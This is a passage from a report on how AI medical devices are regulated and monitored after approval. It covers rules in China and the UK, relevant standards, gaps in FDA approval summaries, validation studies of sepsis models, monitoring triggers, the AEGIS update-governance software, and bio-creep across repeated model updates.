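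When an update only adds training data, China requires the manufacturer to compare the new version with the registered one, using the same test set and performance measures. If the difference is statistically significant, the update is major and needs approval. Otherwise, it is minor.

The rule's effect depends on the size of the test set. If an update to the sepsis alert caused the same 4-point loss of sensitivity as the missing lactate values, the loss would be statistically significant in 500 patients with sepsis but not in 100. A manufacturer with a small test set could therefore treat a harmful update as minor, while one with a very large test set would need approval for a trivial change. Comparing the upper confidence bound on the loss with a degradation limit would avoid both problems.

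### United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. The regulations require programmable devices to perform repeatably and reliably in their intended use, and require manufacturers to reduce the risks from a single fault, but they have no equivalent of Article 15. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Devices Regulation.

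The MHRA has so far relied on shared principles and pilot projects for AI. It published ten principles of good machine learning practice with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021, including testing under clinically relevant conditions. The three agencies added principles for change control plans in 2023. Since 2024, the MHRA has worked with manufacturers through its AI Airlock programme on regulatory problems that their products raise. A national commission set up in September 2025 advises the agency on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

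A manufacturer applying in Britain therefore has more freedom to design its tests but less certainty about what will satisfy an assessor. The plan it wrote for the FDA or an EU assessor is a sensible starting point, with severity levels taken from British hospitals.

### Standards

Standards could supply the detail that the laws leave out, but the existing ones mostly describe methods. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which try to prove that a network's output stays within set bounds for every input in a defined range. A further part on statistical methods has been in preparation and would be closer to the stress tests that most manufacturers can run.

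Formal proof gives a stronger guarantee than sampling, but only for changes that someone can describe mathematically, such as a change in brightness within a set range. A new habit of ordering lactate tests is harder to describe this way because it changes which patients have a result as well as the values in the record.

IEC 63450 is a project to develop a standard for the technical verification and validation of AI-enabled medical devices, so it is the more directly relevant of the two. A draft can help a manufacturer plan its tests, but it can't support a claim of conformity. Before citing the standard, the manufacturer needs to check whether a final edition exists and whether the relevant regulator recognises it.

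For risk analysis, a recognised document is already available. The FDA recommends AAMI CR34971, which applies the risk-management standard ISO 14971 to machine learning.

### What approval summaries disclose

Outsiders learn about the evidence behind an authorised device mainly from its public summary. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined these summaries for 903 devices.

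| What the summary contained | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 | 55.9% |
| A statement that there was no such study | 218 | 24.1% |
| Neither | 180 | 19.9% |

Only the second row is evidence that a clinical study was not done. The manufacturers of the 180 devices in the third row may have run studies that the summaries omit, so the data do not support adding the two rows and claiming that 44% of devices had no clinical study. The 218 devices in the second row may still have passed laboratory tests on stored data.

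Of the 505 devices with a reported study, 41 (8.1%) had a prospective one, in which researchers enrol patients and follow them forward. Results by sex were available for 28.7% and by age for 23.2%. The study that produced these figures did not count stress tests. If most summaries omit separate results for men and women, which are easy to calculate, the absence of a stress test is weak evidence that the manufacturer never ran one.

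The ProScan software marks suspected lesions in videos of the small bowel for a doctor to check. Its summary reports a test on 218 patients, in which the software flagged 127 of the 129 with an abnormality but cleared only 33 of the 89 without one, a specificity of 37%. Specificity was 97.5% for single images, but one flagged image was enough to flag a patient, so rare errors added up over a long video.

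In a clinical study at seven European centres, doctors using the software missed 7 of 105 patients with significant lesions, compared with 22 for doctors without it. Average reading time fell from about 34 minutes to 4. The FDA describes the result as non-inferior, but the summary does not give the margin. Every doctor had read more than 500 such videos, so the result may not hold for beginners, who could rely on the software too much.

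| Question | Status in the summary |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on patients kept out of training | Tested |
| Differences by sex, age and lesion type | Tested, no major differences found |
| Accuracy of the software alone in the European study | Not tested |
| Recognition of the section of the gut in the European study | Not tested |
| Detection of each separate lesion | Unknown |
| Performance on deliberately worsened images | Not mentioned |

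Only the last row matters for robustness, and it is the least certain. The European videos probably varied in quality, as videos from ordinary care do, but the summary gives no results by image quality, so a hospital cannot tell how the software performs on its worst recordings.

The summary also shows why readers need to know the cut-off behind a reported sensitivity. The software looks for lesions only in images that it assigns to the small bowel. When it assigned each image to the most probable section, it got 2,986 of 3,366 small-bowel images right (89%). The reported sensitivity of 99.3% instead uses a cut-off chosen to give the best combination of sensitivity and specificity, apparently on the same images. The software also uses the order of the images to find the boundaries between sections, which may correct many of the wrong assignments.

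The FDA accepted the remaining uncertainty on condition that the manufacturer run a further study after launch and update the labelling with the results. The study must cover the software's performance before a doctor reviews its output.

Chinese summaries have similar gaps. Liu and Yu applied their checklist to the public review report for an approved system that detects breast lesions on ultrasound. The report covered sensitivity, specificity, repeatability, reproducibility and speed, and analysed the influence of factors including equipment, image resolution and type of hospital. Their table lists no robustness or stress test, but they had only the regulator's summary, not the manufacturer's submission, so they could not tell whether such a test existed.

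In another of their examples, the regulator's website gave too little information to judge the testing of software from the company Shukun that detects narrowed coronary arteries. A research paper on the software filled the gap, covering 45 hospitals across development and validation and giving results by sex, age, region, scanner brand and number of detector rows. A buyer who relied on the official record alone would have underestimated the evidence. Before rejecting a device for lack of a stress test, a hospital should therefore ask the manufacturer for the full report, including the severity levels and the limits it set beforehand.

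## Checking the limits after approval

Approval relies on a prediction that the device will perform about as well in hospitals as it did in tests. Hospitals can check that prediction by measuring the device's performance in use, and the manufacturer has to check it again after every update.

### How well test results predict performance in use

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) followed one model from its test data into live use at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model predicts which inpatients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel disease that spreads in hospitals. It ran silently from July 2020 to June 2021, so its scores could not influence treatment.

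The researchers had already tested the model on the previous year's patients, using the hospital's research warehouse, a database that receives records after a delay and some processing. When the live year was over, they extracted the data for that year's patients from the warehouse too. They could then measure the effect of time by comparing the two warehouse years, and the effect of the data feed by comparing the live year's warehouse data with the data the model had received live.

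| Patients | Source of the data | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The AUROC fell by 0.011 between the first test and live use. The live feed lowered it by 0.016, but it rose by 0.005 in the later warehouse data, so time did not cause the fall. There were only 188 infections among 26,864 hospital stays, so the 95% interval for the total change is wide, from a gain of 0.033 to a loss of 0.056, and the fall could be chance. The Brier score worsened almost entirely because of time. It was also poor in both years, since predicting the average risk of 0.7% for every patient would have scored about 0.007.

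The feed's biggest fault was in its data on past medication. In the first half of the live year, replacing those inputs with the warehouse version raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The feed also failed completely on 10 of 356 days. A silent run before launch could reveal both problems, which a manufacturer would miss by testing only on warehouse data.

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues published an external validation in 2021. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarises their findings: the model ranked patients poorly, its probabilities were badly calibrated, its sensitivity was low compared with existing care, and it could have produced a heavy load of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports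 AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 from external tests of version 1.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 triggered the alerts, while version 1 ran in the background without sending any.

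| Version and source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Version 2, Epic's own tests at three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Version 2, in use at four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 1, same patients | 0.65–0.84 |

Epic's AUROC for version 2 was therefore a fair prediction, but a hospital could not use it to set the cut-off. The score needed for a sensitivity of 60% ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100. At those cut-offs, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

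Two features of the study may make version 2 look better than it is. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 10–30% of sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity from 60% to between 42% and 54%. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Only version 2 was sending alerts, and an alert that prompted those steps could help a flagged patient meet the definition.

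As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1. Hospitals can keep using a model after a poor result in an external test, so the monitoring plan needs to state who will act on such a result and when.

### From an approved limit to a monitoring rule

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the basic rule as a formula. A hospital should suspect degradation when

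Performance in the current period < reference performance − tolerated drop

For the invented sepsis alert, the reference sensitivity is 85% and the tolerated drop is 5 points, so the trigger is 80%. The formula doesn't specify how many patients a period should contain. A hospital with 50 admissions a day, 10% of them with sepsis, sees about 150 sepsis patients a month. With 150 patients, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 85% extends 5.7 points in each direction.

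At approval, the manufacturer had to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. A hospital that demanded the same proof every month would usually reject an alert that still performs well, because 150 patients are too few. If the hospital instead acted whenever measured sensitivity fell below 80%, an alert whose performance had not changed would have about a 4% chance of triggering a false alarm each month, and more than a one in three chance over a year. That rate is acceptable for starting a review but too high for withdrawing the alert.

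The hospital can therefore set a stricter test for withdrawal, such as an upper confidence bound below 80% over three months. With 450 sepsis patients, the measured sensitivity would have to be about 76% or lower. A full plan might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Frequency | Patients | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing lactate values | Daily | 50 | More than half of records (30% expected) | Use the fallback and check the laboratory feed |
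| Patients flagged | Weekly | 350 | Below 19% or above 34% (26.5% expected) | Look for changes in patients, inputs or software |
| Sensitivity | Monthly | 150 with sepsis | Below 80% | Clinical and technical review |
| Sensitivity over the last three months | Monthly | 450 with sepsis | Upper 95% bound below 80% | Withdraw the alert |
| Predicted and observed cases | Quarterly | 4,500 | More than 20% apart | Review the calibration |

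The first two triggers lie about three standard errors from the expected value, so chance will rarely set them off. The stress tests also justify withdrawing the alert without waiting for outcomes. If the alert failed its test with 60% of lactate values missing, the hospital should not keep it running for three months with that many missing to confirm the result.

A small hospital would take years to collect 450 sepsis patients, so the manufacturer can pool results from several hospitals. It should also report each hospital's results separately, because a failure at one hospital might not show in the average.

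There are few established trigger values to copy. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews of clinical AI, which consistently recommended monitoring after launch. But the methods, thresholds and responses were poorly standardised, and there was little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

The plan also has to specify whether performance is measured per patient or per score. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as detected if any score before the onset of sepsis exceeded the cut-off, which gave the AUROCs of 0.82–0.92. When they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the range was 0.75–0.86. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second would see a large drop in AUROC even if the model had not changed.

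### Late outcomes and changed treatment

Some outcomes arrive too late for monthly monitoring. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give the example of a blood test for early cancer whose reference standard is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. A fall in the test's sensitivity might not be measurable until those 30 months have passed.

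For sepsis, the delay is shorter but can still bias the sensitivity estimate. If the hospital calculates sensitivity after a week, it counts mainly the patients whom doctors diagnosed quickly, who may be the easiest for the model to detect. The plan should set one waiting period for all patients, such as 30 days after discharge.

In the meantime, the hospital can compare the model's current scores with those from an earlier period, which doesn't require patient outcomes. If the share of flagged patients jumps from 26.5% to 40%, something has changed, although flagging more patients may be correct during an outbreak.

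A working alert also changes the outcomes used to judge it. Clinicians can review a random sample of unflagged patients' records to find cases that staff overlooked, but detecting a fall in sensitivity this way takes many records. About 2% of unflagged patients have sepsis, so a review of 200 records would find about four cases. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the review would find about eight. Even without a fall, it would find eight or more about one time in 20. The review is therefore better for finding out why the alert misses patients than for measuring small losses in sensitivity.

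When early treatment prevents a case, the records don't show that the patient would otherwise have developed the condition. The hospital should record what staff did after each alert and keep both treated and untreated patients in its figures. To estimate how many cases the alerts prevented, it also needs to compare wards that use them with wards that don't.

### Changed inputs and hidden harm

Patient outcomes take time to appear, so many monitoring systems track the model's inputs. This can raise needless alarms, as the Michigan study shows. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 20% differed between the live feed and the warehouse on more than 1% of patient days. Yet the scores from the two sources correlated at 0.9, and the difference in AUROC was small. Most inputs had little influence on the score, or the errors affected few patients.

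Harm can also occur while the inputs look the same. Suppose the sepsis alert still flags 1,325 of 5,000 patients and 500 patients still have sepsis, but different patients now develop it because the disease or its treatment has changed.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 425 | 375 |
| Unflagged patients with sepsis | 75 | 125 |
| Share of patients flagged | 26.5% | 26.5% |
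| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% |

The alert could miss 50 more patients while every chart of inputs and scores stayed flat. Input checks are useful as an early warning, but the hospital still has to measure outcomes.

### AEGIS

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, turn such rules into software that governs repeated updates. The software keeps a fixed set of test patients that no version ever trains on. When new data arrive, it adds them to the training data, retrains the model, tests the new version on the fixed set, and chooses one of four decisions. It checks the conditions in order and stops at the first that applies. These are the main ones in its sepsis example:

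| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| 2 | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below that of the first approved model | Clinical review |
| 3 | Moderate change in the inputs | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 4 | None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm sounds if the version already in use has a sensitivity on the new patients that is below 0.65 or clearly below its earlier result, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have changed. Separating the alarm from the decision on the update is useful because a hospital needs to know both whether to install the new version and whether the current one is still safe. If the software rejects the update and sounds the alarm, the hospital has no safe version to run.

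Afdideh and colleagues tried this on intensive-care records, with 4,067 patients in the fixed set. The drift score is the share of the 34 monitored inputs whose distributions have changed significantly.

| Update | New data | Sensitivity | AUROC | Drift score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial model | 0.723 | 0.922 | 0 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.922–0.924 | 0 | Approve |
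| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.922 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | First hospital only | 0.702 | 0.922 | 0 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortions | 0.697 | 0.920 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | First hospital only | 0.824 | 0.919 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false outcomes and noise | 0.428 | 0.912 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

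Update 7's sensitivity was well above the floor of 0.65 but 0.021 below the reference of 0.723, so the software sent the update to clinical review rather than rejecting it. With a floor alone, it would have passed. But the evidence of a real loss was weak. If sepsis was as common in the fixed set as in the first training data, the set contained about 360 cases, and the tolerance of 0.015 corresponds to about five of them. When the researchers redrew the patients at random, they got the same decision in only 59% of samples.

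The software approved update 8 even though its sensitivity was lower still, 0.026 below the reference. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the alarm suspended the comparison with the reference, and they argue that a risk to the current version strengthens the case for replacing it. That argument holds only if the replacement performs better on the new patients, which the published rules do not check.

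The AUROC would have been a poor trigger because it was still 0.912 for update 10, which missed more than half of the sepsis cases. Each retraining also produced a new cut-off, and the false outcomes in the new data probably led to a bad one. A plan for regular updates therefore has to include a test of the new cut-off along with the new model.

### How many patients it takes to notice a shift

The researchers built updates 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the sequence shows that the rules work as written but does not show how well they detect unplanned changes. A second test used real differences between the two hospitals. For each batch size, the researchers drew 100 batches from the first hospital and 100 from the second, and compared each batch with reference patients from the first hospital. A score of 0.30 was the threshold for moderate drift.

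| Patients per batch | AUROC for telling the hospitals apart | Second-hospital batches above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

No batch from the first hospital crossed the threshold of 0.30. With 100 patients per batch, every batch from the second hospital had a higher drift score than every batch from the first, but none reached 0.30. The threshold was too high for batches of that size. A hospital with 50 admissions a day could wait about ten days to collect 500 patients, or set a lower threshold for smaller batches.

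The score counts statistically significant changes, which are easier to detect in larger batches. The average score for the second hospital rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, although the difference between the hospitals was the same. A very large hospital could therefore cross the threshold because of trivial changes. A measure of how much each input has changed, reported with its uncertainty, would avoid this.

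The drift score also misses changes in how inputs occur together, because it measures each input separately, and it cannot detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. The sepsis model used data from the whole intensive-care stay, including measurements made after sepsis began, so it did not predict sepsis in advance. Afdideh and colleagues describe all their thresholds as illustrative and did not test the software in live care.

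### Small losses across updates

Losses that are acceptable in a single update can add up to an unsafe loss over several. Suppose the sepsis alert starts with a sensitivity of 85% and each update may lose 2 percentage points compared with the previous version. After five updates, sensitivity could be 75%, although every update passed. The same problem in drug trials is called bio-creep, and it can happen faster with software because updates are quick and cheap. A predetermined change control plan needs to specify which version each update is compared with.

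Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them improved. In the first scenario, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that lost points alternated from one update to the next. In the second, proposed updates improved at first, then repeatedly declined and recovered.

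| Updates compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Original version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 |

Comparing each update only with the last version allowed sensitivity to fall by 7 points in the first scenario, and specificity fell by about as much. Comparing only with the original prevented that, but in the second scenario it allowed later updates to lose much of what earlier ones had gained. Comparing with every approved version worked in both scenarios. That policy also made each test stricter to account for the number of tests.

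This protection can slow improvement. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the strict policy reached the same final sensitivity as a comparison with the last version, about 0.80, but took longer. Its sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the whole period, compared with 0.771 under the other policy.

Most of these simulations assume that patients and data stay the same. When the ranking of the models changed repeatedly, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the original model. An update that performs better on last year's patients can perform worse on this year's. Feng and colleagues therefore advise checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying on such a policy, and suggest that experts could review the device every couple of years.

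The AEGIS study also produced bio-creep with real brain scans. In its second example, a model outlines tumours, and the Dice score measures the overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. One approved version scored 0.742 on the fixed test set, and the next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698. If each version were compared with the last approved one and allowed a loss of up to 0.019, all five would pass, and the total loss would be 0.044. If each were compared with the original 0.742, only the first would pass.

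A fixed reference can be too strict if the patients have changed. The fixed set contained scans made after treatment, while the new data came from patients before surgery. The software's actual rule allowed no loss on the fixed set and rejected all five versions, although the four with results on new scans scored 0.90 or higher on those scans. If the hospital still treats both groups, rejecting these versions protects the patients scanned after treatment. If it now sees mostly patients before surgery, the fixed set no longer represents its patients. The manufacturer can add a second test set of recent patients and run the original model on it too, so that all versions are compared on the same patients.

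### What adverse-event reports miss

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 such reports for a set of 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them.

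That does not mean the two products are the most dangerous, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and a careful manufacturer may report more. All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but in both cases the person reporting the death did not link it to the device.

The main problem is that the system collects individual events, while degradation appears only across groups. Better forms would not solve this. A model that gives 100 patients an 80% risk of a disease is badly calibrated if only 30 of them have it, but no single case proves this, because even a well-calibrated model would give an 80% risk to some patients without the disease. Likewise, a 5-point loss in the sepsis alert's sensitivity would look like 25 ordinary missed cases among 5,000 admissions.

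Staff may also ignore a useless alert without reporting it. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than those for comparable devices without AI, but this is weak evidence that AI devices are safer.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in their training data or conditions of use, and submit performance updates. They acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know when the patients have changed. A quarterly report could show a 5-point loss in the sepsis alert's performance only if hospitals had measured their outcomes and shared them with the manufacturer.
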